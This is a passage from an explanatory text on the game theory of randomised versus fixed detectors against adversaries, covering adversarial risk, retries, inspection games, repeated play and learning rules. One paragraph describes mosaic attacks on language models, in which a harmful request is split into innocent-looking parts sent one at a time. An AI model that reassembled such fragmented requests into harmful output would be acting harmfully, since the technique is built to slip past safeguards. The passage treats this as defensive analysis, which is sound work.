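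But an attacker who knows the rule can defeat it. After using method 1, the attacker changes some small detail, such as the brightness of one pixel, until the checksum is odd, which takes two tries on average. B then decides every case, all the manipulated items pass, and accuracy falls to 50%. Changing the checksum doesn't help the attacker against the mix. The theorem still holds, because method 1 followed by this search wasn't on the original list of methods. But the attacker chose it after seeing the rule, and could do the same against any replacement rule.

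A longer list doesn't solve the problem if the attacker can always add to it. Dvoretzky and his co-authors showed by counterexample that their result does not extend to infinitely many distributions without further restrictions. *On Dvoretzky–Wald–Wolfowitz theorem on nonrandomized statistical decisions* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2005) extends the result in a different way, to very general sets of decisions and loss functions, which would cover a detector that reports a score instead of a label.

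Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2017), in *On a generalization of the Dvoretzky-Wald-Wolfowitz theorem*, identify a restriction that does allow infinitely many distributions. Roughly, some detail of each observation must still vary once everything the opponent's choice affects is known. In one of their examples, an observation is a point in a square, and the opponent's choice affects how likely each horizontal position is but not how the vertical position varies. The vertical position can then serve as the coin. A detector could use a number that the defender's server attaches to each item on arrival, provided the attacker can neither influence it nor see it in time to adapt. The rule would be formally deterministic, but its protection would depend on hiding that number, just as a mix depends on hiding the random draw.

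The requirement that distributions be atomless also matters in practice. If a spammer sends a million identical copies of a message, a deterministic detector must pass or block them all, while a mix can block half. A distribution over digital files is never strictly atomless, because there are only finitely many files, but it comes close if no single file makes up a noticeable share of the traffic.

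### Why an optimal fixed detector doesn't make mixing pointless

In 2021, Pranjal Awasthi, Natalie Frank and Mehryar Mohri proved that, for two labels and under mild assumptions, some deterministic classifier achieves the lowest possible adversarial risk. Muni Sreenivas Pydi and Varun Jog reached a similar result. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues point out that these theorems assume the defender can choose from practically every classifier that can be defined mathematically, whereas a real defender chooses from a much smaller set, such as all straight lines or all neural networks of a certain size. The theorems therefore don't rule out a benefit from mixing for a real defender.

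Gnecco Heredia and colleagues give a condition under which mixing does not help against an item-by-item attacker. A detector's region is the set of items it flags. If the union and the intersection of any two regions on the menu are also regions on the menu, no randomised ensemble has a lower risk than the best detector on the menu. This follows from the thresholding theorem. A weighted vote with positive weights flags an item when every detector in at least one of certain groups flags it, so the vote's region is a union of intersections of the menu's regions and is already on the menu.

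The set of all classifiers meets this condition. So does a family of thresholds on a single score, because one of any two regions always contains the other. Straight lines don't, because the overlap of two half-planes is a wedge. This is why a mix could do better than any single classifier in the four-point example, where the zero-risk rule was a wedge and the only classifiers available were straight lines.

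A small menu can meet the condition too. A defender with detectors A and B can add two rules, "flag if either does" and "flag only if both do". Unions and intersections of these four produce nothing new, so the defender never needs to mix them. The menu grows quickly with more detectors, to up to 18 rules for three detectors and 166 for four, not counting the rules that give every item the same label.

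The matching penny gap, which measures how far detectors have separate weaknesses, leads to the same conclusion. If two optimal detectors on an unrestricted menu had separate weaknesses on a positive share of items, an equal mix would beat them both. Thresholding that mix would give a deterministic detector that also beat them, so they couldn't have been optimal. When a mix of equally good detectors does beat its members, a better detector exists that isn't on the menu.

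The existence theorems prove that a better detector exists, but they don't show a defender how to train one. Thresholding a mix does give a way to build a detector, but that detector is only guaranteed to be at least as good as the mix and may be far from the best possible. Gnecco Heredia and colleagues also leave open how much more complex the set of threshold rules is than the original menu, and a more complex set may be harder to learn reliably from limited data.

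### More than two labels

The thresholding theorem fails for three labels. *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) gives a counterexample with three points, each with its own label. In the version that Gnecco Heredia and colleagues work through, each point has a third of the items, and the attacker can move any two of the points to the same place but not all three. The labels could be those of a detector that decides whether a picture is an unaltered photograph, a photograph with local edits or wholly synthetic.

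A deterministic classifier has to assign one label to each meeting place, so for any two points, at least one is vulnerable. At most one of the three points can be safe, which means the risk is at least ⅔. A randomised classifier can instead choose between the two relevant labels with equal probability at each meeting place. It is right half the time wherever the attacker moves an item, so its risk is ½. No classifier can do better, because the attacker can make the two labels equally common at every meeting place by sending half the items from each point to each of its two meeting places.

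This randomised classifier is an equal mix of six deterministic ones. Each ranks the labels in a different order and, where two points can meet, gives the higher-ranked label. A point is safe only under the two classifiers that rank its label first, so it is vulnerable under the other four, but a single move fools only three of the six. The gap between these shares is 4/6 − 3/6 = 1/6 at every point, which equals the difference between the risks of ⅔ and ½.

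With two labels, a deterministic rule can give every disputed point the same label and so protect one class completely. If the classes are equally common, this is as good as protecting both half the time. With three labels, favouring one label still protects only one class and leaves the other two open to attack. The attacker's limits also matter, because an attacker who could move all three points to the same place could force a risk of ⅔ on any classifier, randomised or not.

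Mixing can help much more when there are more labels. Suppose there are ten equally common points, each with its own label and each 1.9 units from every other, which is possible in nine dimensions. An attacker who can move items by up to 1 unit can bring any two of the points to the same place, but never three. By the same reasoning as before, the best deterministic classifier is right 10% of the time and the best randomised one 50%.

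In their 2025 paper, Gnecco Heredia and colleagues construct several distributions on which randomising significantly reduces the lowest achievable risk. They also identify three structural conditions on the positions of the data points that are necessary for randomisation to help. Their results concern separate points and do not establish how often real data meet those conditions. A defender who only needs to tell genuine items from manipulated ones can avoid the issue by merging all the manipulated labels into one, so that the two-label theorem applies again.

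### Fixing the draws in advance

A threshold rule requires the exact value of p(x), but some randomised detectors have infinitely many possible draws, such as the common design that adds fresh random noise to each item before labelling it. Applying a threshold to this kind of detector gives a generalised form of randomised smoothing, a defence that labels an item by the most common answer over many noisy copies. In practice, the defender can only estimate p(x) from a sample of copies, so the labels stay somewhat random if the defender draws a new sample each time.

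Ahmadi, Bhandari and colleagues (2024), in *Distributional Adversarial Loss*, remove it by drawing the random numbers once. The defender draws t sets of random numbers, keeps them, and labels every future item by a majority vote of the t resulting classifiers. Suppose that the randomised classifier has adversarial risk ε and that the attacker has at most N possible alterations of each item. For any margin η between 0 and ½ and any small δ, they prove that

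t = (100/η²) × log(N/δ) draws

are enough for the fixed vote to have a risk of at most

δ + 2ε/(1 − 2η)

with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of draws. The number of draws depends on N because the attacker can study the fixed vote and search for an alteration on which it happens to go wrong. The sample has to be representative for every alteration at once.

The bound on the majority vote's risk is about twice the mix's risk because the vote fixes the cutoff at one half. If a mix errs just over half the time on 20% of items and never on the rest, its risk is just over 10%, but a majority vote can err on the whole 20%. With two labels, the defender can avoid this doubling by also choosing the cutoff. With more labels, matching the mix's risk exactly may be impossible, but a majority vote is still right whenever fewer than half of the draws are wrong, so the bound of roughly double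 still holds.

The theorem can require a very large number of draws. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels contains 3,072 brightness values. If the attacker can change each one by up to 8 steps in either direction, there are up to 17³⁰⁷² possible alterations. With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 87 million draws. With that many draws, if the randomised classifier has a risk of 10%, the theorem guarantees only that the vote's risk won't exceed 26%.

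Ahmadi and colleagues used far fewer draws. They started from a defence that replaces some of an image network's filters with random ones. They trained 11 networks, each with its own fixed set of random filters, and took a majority vote. They compared this with a majority vote over 30 runs of a network that drew new filters each time.

| Test on the CIFAR-10 images | 11 fixed sets of filters | 30 fresh sets of filters |
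|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 86.0% | 85.8% |
| Single-step attack (FGSM) | 66.0% | 64.5% |
| Repeated-step attack (PGD) | 63.0% | 62.5% |
| Combination of attacks (AutoAttack) | 67.0% | 65.9% |

The fixed vote was slightly more accurate on every test, so removing the randomness didn't reduce measured accuracy. But both systems voted, so the experiment doesn't compare a vote with a single random draw. Each of the 11 networks also trained with the filters it would later use, which may explain the small advantage. Both systems scored higher under AutoAttack than under PGD, although AutoAttack is normally the harder test. This suggests the attacks didn't find the worst alterations, in which case both systems' true worst-case accuracy is lower than their scores.

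Ahmadi and colleagues give a reason unrelated to accuracy for preferring a deterministic classifier, which is that in important decisions the same input should always get the same label. An applicant rejected because of an unlucky random draw has a grievance that they would not have under a fixed rule.

### The cost of running every detector

A mix runs one detector per item, but a vote over M detectors may have to run all of them. With ten large networks, replacing a mix with a vote could take ten times as much computation, which the theorem doesn't account for. If computation is limited, the alternative to a mix of ten large networks may be a single large network or a vote among ten small ones, and neither is certain to match the mix. A defender can reduce the computation by ending the vote once the remaining detectors can't change the result, but an attacker who aims for close votes can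 limit the saving.

Thresholding assumes that the defender can get every detector's output on the same item, but some detectors can't run together. The utility company in the pipeline example has three sensors and four places to watch, so it would need a fourth sensor to know what a different placement would have detected.

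## What changes when the game is repeated or the attacker sees the draw?

Mixing stops helping if the attacker sees the draw before acting, and it can do harm if the attacker can retry a failed item without penalty. Repeating the game changes the best mix only if something carries over between rounds, such as a limited stock of inspections or private information that one side's moves reveal. The games below are zero-sum unless stated otherwise, and the attacker knows the menu of detectors and the probability of each.

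### When the draw leaks

Lin and colleagues argue that randomising doesn't help the defender if the attacker sees which sensor configuration is in place before choosing a route. The defender's expected payoff is then an average of the payoffs from always using each configuration openly. An average can't exceed its largest term, so the best single configuration does at least as well as any mix.

In the earlier example with a value of 65%, the defender drew A with probability 0.375 and B otherwise. Used openly, A guarantees 40% and B guarantees 50%. If the attacker sees every draw, the mix's accuracy is

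0.375 × 40% + 0.625 × 50% = 46.25%

and the defender would do better to use B every time.

Partial leaks do less damage than one might expect. If the attacker sees the draw with probability ρ, and otherwise knows only the probabilities, the same mix has an accuracy of

(1 − ρ) × 65% + ρ × 46.25%

This is above 50% as long as ρ is below 0.8. Drawing A with probability 0.375 remains optimal until the leak reaches 80%, and beyond that the defender should always use B. Munich's habitual fare dodgers exploited a leak of this kind by recognising inspectors before any checks began.

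### Announcing the probabilities

By the minimax theorem, announcing the probabilities does not hurt the defender in a zero-sum game, though revealing the draw can. Lin and colleagues identify a weighted zero-sum version of their sensor game in which announcing the probabilities is also harmless.

In other games, a binding announcement can help the defender, but the result may depend on what an indifferent attacker does. In the one-period inspection game, checking exactly 20% of the time makes attacking and honesty equally profitable. If indifferent attackers attack, the defender has to check slightly more than 20% of the time to deter them. No frequency is best, because any frequency above 20% could be slightly lower and still deter them. Lin and colleagues construct a sensor game with the same difficulty, where the defender can get arbitrarily close to a certain payoff but can't reach it.

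Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, estimated how much openness weakens an image classifier's security. Their attacker can't query the target model, so it prepares altered images on a surrogate, a stand-in model of its own. Each side chooses between an undefended model and one built to resist altered images. Across nine attacks and 181 models, attacks generally worked better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended, so the attacker wants to match the defender's choice and the defender wants to avoid a match.

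For one of the stronger attacks, VNI-FGSM, the target's error rates on ImageNet photographs were as follows.

| | Undefended target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended surrogate | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended surrogate | 34.84% | 36.41% |

In equilibrium, the defender uses the undefended model 21.53% of the time, the attacker uses an undefended surrogate 5.28% of the time, and the error rate is 36.07%. Always using a defended model gives an error rate of 36.41%, so mixing lowers it by 0.34 percentage points, or about 17 of the 5,000 test photographs.

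Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of nine attacks on two image sets, ImageNet and CIFAR-10, which contains small images. Mixing helped in 11 of the 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. In those 11 cases, the defender used the undefended model 0.6% to 21.5% of the time. When the attacker could also choose among the attacks, mixing gained 0.18 points on ImageNet and nothing on CIFAR-10.

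These differences measure how much security a defender loses by being unable to mix, because the paper's transparent defender has to commit to one kind of model. The paper attributes the loss to transparency, but a defender could announce a 21.53% chance of using the undefended model and lose nothing, as long as each draw stayed secret.

The gains are small because the two kinds of model are so unequal. An attacker who uses the wrong surrogate against a defended model loses only 6.4 points, while a defender caught using an undefended model gets 58% of images wrong. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that mixing defences with more distinct weaknesses might help much more, but they didn't test this.

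### Free retries

Suppose that each attempt gets past the defender with probability ½ and that the attacker needs only one success. Five attempts with a fresh draw each time succeed with probability

1 − (½)⁵ ≈ 97%

A fixed detector gives the same item the same answer every time, so sending it five times achieves no more than sending it once.

An attacker can resubmit the same item until a randomised detector mislabels it. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, call this the Nag Factor, after children who keep asking until a parent gives in. It matters most when attempts take little effort and carry little risk, and a success is valuable. The attacker needs no skill and only has to see the label the detector returns. If the detector labels an item correctly with probability p, it labels it correctly on all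 of N independent attempts with probability pᴺ.

Lucas and colleagues compare this with a version of the same classifier that reuses one set of random numbers for every prediction. On average, the two are equally accurate on the first attempt, and only the randomised version gets worse after that. Results for individual items can differ, because an unlucky fixed draw will get some items wrong every time.

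To test the argument on randomised smoothing, they classified 100,000 noisy copies of each test image and grouped the results into votes of various sizes. With repeated attempts, the randomised version became less accurate than the fixed one at every vote size, including the 100 copies used in the original defence. Larger votes reduce the loss of accuracy because their results vary less between attempts.

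The harm from retries also depends on how errors are spread across items. A mix that is always right on 60% of items and always wrong on the rest stays at 60% accuracy however often the attacker retries. One that is right 60% of the time on every item starts at the same accuracy, but gets only 8% of items right five times in a row.

### Keeping the same draw

A defender can limit retries by keeping one draw for each item or each user, but this helps only against an attacker who keeps sending the same thing. Take the earlier detectors with risks of 40% and 50% and separate weaknesses on 30% of items, and suppose that no manipulation ever fools both. Then only A is vulnerable on a further 10% of items, and only B on a further 20%. An item-by-item attacker who learns whether each attempt succeeded, and can change the manipulation between attempts, causes these errors:

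| Policy | 1 attempt | 2 attempts | 5 attempts | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Equal mix, new draw for each attempt | 30% | 45% | 58% | 60% |
| Equal mix, one draw kept for each item | 30% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The mix's ten-point advantage over A disappears on the second attempt. If a detector is drawn anew for each attempt, the attacker eventually succeeds on every item where either detector is vulnerable, which makes the mix worse than B alone. If the first draw is kept, an attacker who fails on an item where the detectors have separate weaknesses learns which detector is in use and can target it on the second attempt. The risk then stays at 45%, the average of A's and B's risks, the same as when the attacker sees the draw.

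Keeping the same draw can be worse for the defender than redrawing. Suppose the defender has ten equally likely detectors, and each of the attacker's ten manipulations fools a different one. If the defender keeps the draw, an attacker who tries the manipulations one by one has a 50% chance of success within five attempts and is certain to succeed within ten. If the defender redraws before each attempt, those chances fall to 41% and 65%. But if the attacker can only resend one manipulation, the chance of success stays at 10% when the defender keeps the draw and reaches 41% after five attempts when the defender redraws.

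A defender can compute the draw from the file's contents and a secret key, so that identical copies get the same detector. But an attacker can then get a new draw by changing a single pixel. Tying the draw to the user's account prevents this, but the attacker can still get a new draw by opening another account, and can use what they learn from one item on the next. Per-account draws therefore suit a service where accounts are expensive and each user submits only a few items.

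An attacker who knows a fixed draw can also design an attack for it. Lucas and colleagues fixed the random numbers in three published defences and gave the attacker full access. Two defences lost little or no robustness. The third adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating model, and its accuracy under attack fell from 88% to 67%. Alternating between two sets of noise raised accuracy to 83%, and using three sets matched the original. Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the protection came from removing the noise, not from its randomness.

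Penalties deal with retries more directly. Suppose a success earns the attacker G, each failure costs L, and each attempt succeeds with probability s. An attacker who keeps trying until one attempt succeeds will fail (1 − s)/s times on average, so the expected payoff is

G − L × (1 − s)/s

This is positive exactly when sG > (1 − s)L, which is also the condition for a single attempt to be worthwhile. Unlimited retries therefore don't make an unprofitable attack profitable, provided the attacker incurs the penalty every time.

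Drawing again at each check helps the defender when a single attempt has to pass several checks. Lin and colleagues describe an intruder who must choose one of two branches at each of two stages. The defender makes a single draw that leaves either the first branch or the second branch unwatched at both stages. An intruder who takes the same branch both times gets through with probability ½. If the defender drew separately for each stage, every route would succeed with probability ¼. With five stages, the intruder's chance would still be ½ under a single draw but about 3% under separate draws.

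### Many rounds of the same game

If nothing carries over between rounds, repeating a zero-sum game doesn't change its value per round. The defender can use the one-round mix with a new draw each time, which guarantees the value in every round whatever happened before. The attacker can do the same. Even a complete record of past draws doesn't help the attacker, because the next draw is independent of them.

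The guarantee requires each draw to be independent of earlier draws. If a defender with two detectors avoids using the same one twice in a row, the two will alternate, and the attacker can predict every draw after the first. The guarantee also requires the defender to know the right mix already, rather than having to learn it from past rounds.

### A limited number of inspections

A limit on the number of inspections links the rounds, because each inspection used leaves fewer for later. *Recursive Inspection Games* builds on a classical model by Melvin Dresher, in which an inspector has m inspections to use over n periods. The inspectee commits at most one violation and can see when each inspection happens. The inspector gets 1 for catching the violation, −1 for missing it, and 0 if there is none.

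With two periods and one inspection, the inspector's payoffs depend on what both sides do in the first period.

| | Inspectee acts legally | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | −1 | 1 |
| Inspector waits | 0 | −1 |

The −1 in the top row arises because the inspector has no inspections left, so the inspectee can safely violate in the second period. The 0 arises because an inspector who has waited is certain to inspect next, which deters the inspectee. If the inspector inspects first with probability p, then

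against legal action: −p
against a violation: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

These are equal at p = 1/3, so the value is −1/3. The inspectee also violates in the first period with probability 1/3.

Choosing the period with a fair coin would guarantee the inspector only −1/2, because the inspectee could wait to see whether the inspection happened in the first period and violate in the second if it did. The inspector therefore has to save the inspection for the second period with probability 2/3.

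Longer games reduce to shorter ones. Let v(n, m) be the value with n periods and m inspections left.

| | Inspectee acts legally | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | v(n − 1, m − 1) | 1 |
| Inspector waits | v(n − 1, m) | −1 |

The recursion starts from v(n, 0) = −1 for n of at least 1, since a violation is then safe, and v(n, m) = 0 when there are enough inspections for every remaining period. In each other case, the inspector chooses p so that

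v(n, m) = p × v(n − 1, m − 1) + (1 − p) × v(n − 1, m) = 2p − 1

*Recursive Inspection Games* gives the solution in closed form. Write C(n, i) for the number of ways to choose i things from n, and let s(n, m) = C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m). Then

v(n, m) = −C(n − 1, m)/s(n, m)
probability of inspecting now = s(n − 1, m − 1)/s(n, m)

With ten periods and three inspections, the inspector inspects in the first period with probability 46/176, or 26%. In the second period, the probability is 20% if there was an inspection in the first and 28% if there wasn't. The value of the game is about −0.48.

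With one inspection in twelve months, the inspector visits in the first month with probability 1/13. If the inspection is still unused, the probability rises to 1/12 in the second month, 1/11 in the third, and so on until the last month, when a visit is certain. At the start of the year, each of the first eleven months has a 1/13 chance of the visit and the last month has 2/13. The game's value is −11/13, so a single inspection gives little protection over a year.

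Real inspectors usually don't learn about violations they missed, so they might be unable to follow such a plan. The paper extends the model to several violations with different rewards. It proves that when the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, the inspector's probabilities don't depend on how many violations have succeeded or on their rewards. The inspector needs to know only how many periods and inspections remain, and the ratio of penalty to reward.

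### A defender with no memory

The inspector can randomise one period at a time because it remembers how many inspections it has used. By a theorem of Harold Kuhn, a player who remembers everything it has seen and done can achieve the same results by randomising at each turn as by randomising once over complete plans. A defender who forgets earlier rounds may do better to randomise over complete plans. *Reflections and Fragments* (La Malfa, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about mosaic attacks on language models, in which an attacker splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts and sends them one at a time. A defender who sees only the current message doesn't meet Kuhn's condition.

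Suppose that two answers are harmless separately but harmful together. A defender with no record of the conversation can toss a coin once to decide whether to answer only the first message or only the second, and keep to that choice. It then answers each message half the time and never answers both. If it tossed a new coin for each message, it would answer both a quarter of the time. Keeping to a single random choice lets the defender coordinate its answers without remembering the conversation.

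La Malfa and colleagues therefore define their game over mixes of whole plans. The number of plans is finite, so the minimax theorem applies and the game has a value even if the defender remembers nothing. A defender limited to randomising message by message may not be able to guarantee that value.

### Using a secret gives it away

Repetition also matters when one side knows something the other doesn't. The theory of such games began with reports that Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler wrote for the United States Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in the 1960s, according to *On repeated zero-sum games with incomplete information and asymptotically bounded values* (2015). *Solving Two-State Markov Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (Ashkenazi-Golan, Rainer and Solan, 2019) presents three of Aumann and Maschler's examples, which are easy to translate into detection games.

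Suppose two routes each have a sensor, but only one sensor works. The defender knows which one, while the attacker thinks each has a 50% chance of being the working one. In each round, the defender monitors one sensor and the attacker takes one route. The defender scores 1 if the attacker takes the monitored route and its sensor works, and 0 otherwise. After each round, the attacker sees which sensor the defender monitored.

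In a single round, the defender should monitor the working sensor, which catches the attacker half the time. If the defender does this in every round, then after the first round the attacker knows which sensor works and always takes the other route, so the defender's long-run detection rate is 0. If the defender instead ignores what it knows and chooses a sensor by a coin toss in every round, the attacker learns nothing from its choices. Whichever route the attacker takes, the sensor there works with probability ½ and the defender is monitoring it with probability ½, so the long-run detection rate is ¼.

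More generally, if the attacker believes the first sensor works with probability p, a defender who ignores its information earns p(1 − p) per round. Ignoring the information is the best long-run policy in this game.

In another game the defender should use its information freely. Suppose the defender can guard only one of two sites, and one site holds something valuable. Guarding that site every time reveals where the valuable item is, but the defender loses nothing because the site always has a guard. If the defender instead chose a site at random to hide the item's location, it would lose the item in a quarter of rounds. Unlike in the previous game, the attacker can't do anything useful with what the defender's choices reveal.

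Aumann and Maschler proved the general rule, which *The Maxmin Value of Repeated Games with Incomplete Information on One Side* (2025) restates. Let u(p) be the value of one round in which neither side uses any private information and both assign probability p to the first state. Then the informed side's long-run average payoff is the concavification of u, evaluated at p. The concavification is the smallest concave function that is nowhere below u, and its graph bridges any dips in u with straight lines. The informed side can achieve this payoff by revealing some information once, at the start, and ignoring the rest afterwards.

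Sometimes the defender does best by revealing part of what it knows. In Aumann and Maschler's third example, the defender chooses top or bottom and the attacker chooses left or right. In the good state, the defender gets 1 for top-left and 2 for bottom-right. In the bad state, it gets −2 and −1 for the same outcomes. All other outcomes are worth 0. If the good state has probability 2/3, the defender gets 0 per round by ignoring its information and 2/9 by revealing it completely.

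The defender can earn an average of 1/3 per round by signalling the state with its first move. In the bad state, it always makes the "bad" move. In the good state, it makes the "bad" move a quarter of the time and the "good" move otherwise. After the "good" move, the attacker knows the state is good, and the defender earns 2/3 per round. After the "bad" move, the attacker thinks the state is good with probability 1/3, and the defender earns 0 per round. Each move occurs half the time, so the average is 1/3.

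These are long-run averages. Over a limited number of rounds, a defender can hide its information until the last round and use it then, when the attacker can no longer respond. In games where u is zero for every p, the informed side's total gain over N rounds grows no faster than √N, according to the 2015 paper, so its average gain per round shrinks towards zero.

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues study games in which the state changes at random times and only one side sees it change. What that side revealed earlier gradually becomes less relevant, so its best policy can alternate between periods of hiding and revealing information.

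### Many observations of one user

Repetition can help the defender when the attacker has the secret, even though it hurt the defender who used a secret in the sensor example. In *Game-Theoretic Neyman-Pearson Detection to Combat Strategic Evasion*, Hu, Chen and Zhu (2022) consider a detector that must decide from a series of messages whether a user is normal or abnormal. The attacker knows the user's type, which stays fixed, and can distort the messages, but faces a larger penalty the more their distribution differs from the original.

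The detector combines the evidence from all the messages so far. Suppose 70% of an abnormal user's log-ins fail, compared with 30% of a normal user's. If nobody distorts the record, each failure multiplies the odds that the user is abnormal by 7/3, and each success multiplies them by 3/7. After ten failures and five successes, the odds are about 69 times their starting value.

Hu and colleagues simulated fifteen observations with these two rates. They compared a passive detector, which takes the messages at face value, with a proactive one, which allows for distortion. Both detectors' detection rates approached 100% and their false-alarm rates approached zero. Compared with a detector that faced no attacker, the passive detector was slower to reach full detection and the proactive one was slower to eliminate false alarms.

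This result depends on the penalty for distortion. Without one, the attacker could give an abnormal user's messages the same distribution as a normal user's, and the detector could not tell them apart however many it observed. The result also depends on the detector being able to link messages to one user. An attacker who can open a new account for each attempt starts each one with no record and a new draw.

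### When the two sides share an interest

If the game isn't zero-sum, repetition can sustain outcomes that wouldn't last in a single round. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain a wide range of outcomes by threatening to punish anyone who deviates, as long as each side does better than the worst the other could inflict on it. In a zero-sum game, the two sides can't gain from cooperating, because no outcome is better for both of them than another.

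In the one-period inspection game, the defender gained by committing to check 25% of the time, but had a reason to stop checking once the attacker was honest. A public record of past checks can replace a binding commitment, since a defender who stopped would save money now but face more attacks later. Holding the attacker to an arrangement is harder, because the defender can't punish an attack it doesn't detect.

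## Do players who learn from repeated play reach the equilibrium?

In a zero-sum game, if both sides learn from experience, their average play approaches a mixed equilibrium. The mix each side uses from day to day may still circle the equilibrium or drift away from it. A defender with a good learning rule does nearly as well on average as the value of the game, whatever the attacker does, but only if they find out afterwards which items were manipulated.

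The main example is the game with a value of 65%. Detector A is right 90% of the time against method 1 and 40% against method 2, while detector B is right 50% of the time against method 1 and 80% against method 2. In equilibrium, the defender draws A with probability 0.375 and the attacker uses each method half the time. Here, neither side knows these probabilities in advance. The attacker may know the defender's learning rule and the full history of earlier rounds, but doesn't see which detector the defender draws in the current round.

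### Fictitious play

George Brown proposed fictitious play around 1950 as a procedure for solving games. In each round, each player makes the single choice that does best against the frequencies of the opponent's choices so far. In the example, the defender uses A if the attacker has used method 1 more than half the time, and B if less. The attacker uses method 2 if the defender has used A more than 37.5% of the time, and method 1 if less.

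Suppose the two sides start with A and method 1, and repeat their last choice when there is a tie. The defender then uses A for 3 rounds, B for 14, A for 14, B for 32 and A for 24. After these runs, A's share of all rounds so far is 100%, 18%, 55%, 27% and 47%, respectively. The defender never stops switching, but A's share swings less and less widely around 37.5%.

In *An Iterative Method of Solving a Game*, Robinson (1951) proved that this happens in every finite zero-sum game. After t rounds, let V be the total accuracy that the best single detector would have had against the attacker's past methods. Let U be the total accuracy of the defender's past detectors against the single method that is worst for them. The value of the game always lies between U/t and V/t, so Robinson had to show that V − U grows more slowly than t.

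Robinson argues by induction on the size of the table and divides the rounds into long blocks. If some detector or method is never a best reply during a block, the players are in effect playing a smaller game, for which the result already holds, so V − U grows very little. If every detector and method is a best reply at some point in the block, their totals can't be far apart at the end of it, so V − U is at most a fixed multiple of the block's length, however long the game has lasted. Either way, (V − U)/t shrinks to zero.

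The gap may shrink very slowly. With m detectors and n methods, Robinson's argument implies that the gap after t rounds shrinks at least as fast as t^(−1/(m+n−2)), according to *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025). For ten detectors and ten methods, halving the gap could take about 262,000 (2¹⁸) times as many rounds. In 1959 Samuel Karlin conjectured a faster rate of t^(−1/2), at which halving the gap takes four times as many rounds.

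Daskalakis and Pan (2014), in *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play*, disproved this conjecture for players who may break ties in the least helpful way. Wang then found a game with ten choices per side where the rate is t^(−1/3) even though no ties occur after the first round. Abernethy, Lazarsfeld and Wibisono (2026), in *Arbitrarily Slow Polynomial Convergence of Fictitious Play*, extended this to t^(−1/k) for every whole number k ≥ 2, using (k + 1)² − 5 choices per side. With 76 choices per side (k = 8), halving the gap takes 256 times as many rounds. This slowdown cannot occur with two detectors and two methods, because Robinson's rate is then already t^(−1/2).

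Predictability is a bigger problem for a defender than speed. Fictitious play involves no randomness, so an attacker who knows the rule can work out which detector comes next. The attacker would then use method 2 against A and method 1 against B. The defender would end up using each detector half the time, with an accuracy of 45%, lower than the 50% from always using B.

### Multiplicative weights

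The multiplicative weights algorithm avoids this by drawing the detector at random and changing the probabilities gradually. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, present it as a way to play a repeated game without knowing the payoffs. With N detectors, the steps are:

1. Give every detector a weight wᵢ of 1.
2. In each round, draw detector i with probability qᵢ = wᵢ / Σₖ wₖ.
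3. After the round, find the loss ℓᵢ of every detector, which is 1 if it would have been wrong on the item and 0 if right.
4. Multiply each weight wᵢ by e^(−ηℓᵢ) and return to step 2.

The learning rate η determines how strongly the defender reacts to an error. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi (2006), in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, prove that over T rounds

regret ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T), which gives

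regret ≤ √((T ln N)/2)

The proof follows the total weight W, which starts at N. If the best single detector makes L* errors, its final weight is e^(−ηL*), so W can't end below that. In each round, W is multiplied by Σᵢ qᵢ e^(−ηℓᵢ). By an inequality of Wassily Hoeffding, this factor is at most e^(−ηm + η²/8), where m is the mix's expected loss in that round. If L is the mix's expected loss over all T rounds, then

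e^(−ηL*) ≤ N × e^(−ηL + η²T/8)

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the first bound on the regret, L − L*.

For two detectors and 1,000 rounds, η is 0.074 and the regret is at most 18.6. If only A is wrong in the first round, the probability of choosing A falls from 50% to 48%. Once A has made ten more errors than B, that probability is 32%.

### From low regret to the value of the game

The best single detector in hindsight does at least as well as any fixed mix of detectors. The equilibrium mix would be right on at least 650 of the 1,000 items on average, so a defender with a regret of at most 18.6 is right on at least 631 in expectation. That accuracy of about 63% is two points below the game's value of 65%, and the defender doesn't need to know the table to reach it. Luck in the draws adds a standard deviation of up to 1.6 points.

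A defender who learns can also do much better than the equilibrium mix if the attacker is naive. Against an attacker who always uses method 1, A is right 90% of the time, so the learning defender is right at least 88% of the time. The equilibrium mix is right only 65% of the time.

Freund and Schapire's analysis shows that the bound depends on the number of detectors, not the number of attacks. Fifty detectors would raise it from 18.6 to 44.2. The bound also holds for any sequence of errors, so it covers an item-by-item attacker, although the value of that game may be lower. A defender who doesn't know the number of rounds can lower η as the game goes on. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi's bound for this version is about twice as large, which would reduce the guarantee to 61%.

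If both sides have low regret, their average mixes are close to an equilibrium. Let g be the average accuracy over T rounds, and let R_D and R_A be the defender's and the attacker's regret. By the definition of regret,

accuracy of the best detector against the attacker's average mix ≤ g + R_D/T
accuracy of the defender's average mix against the worst method ≥ g − R_A/T

The left-hand side of the first line is at least the value v, because some detector always does that well against a known mix. So g is at least v − R_D/T, and the defender's average mix guarantees at least

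v − (R_D + R_A)/T

If each side's regret is 18.6 after 1,000 rounds, the defender's average mix guarantees at least 61.3%. A defender can therefore find a good mix by simulating repeated play. If the simulated attacker always plays the best reply to the current mix, the attacker's regret is at most zero, and the guarantee rises to 63.1%. Freund and Schapire used the same argument in a short proof of the minimax theorem.

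The average mix is safe only because the attacker also had low regret. If the attacker had never used method 2, the defender would have learned to use A almost all the time, which guarantees little more than 40%.

### What the defender needs to find out

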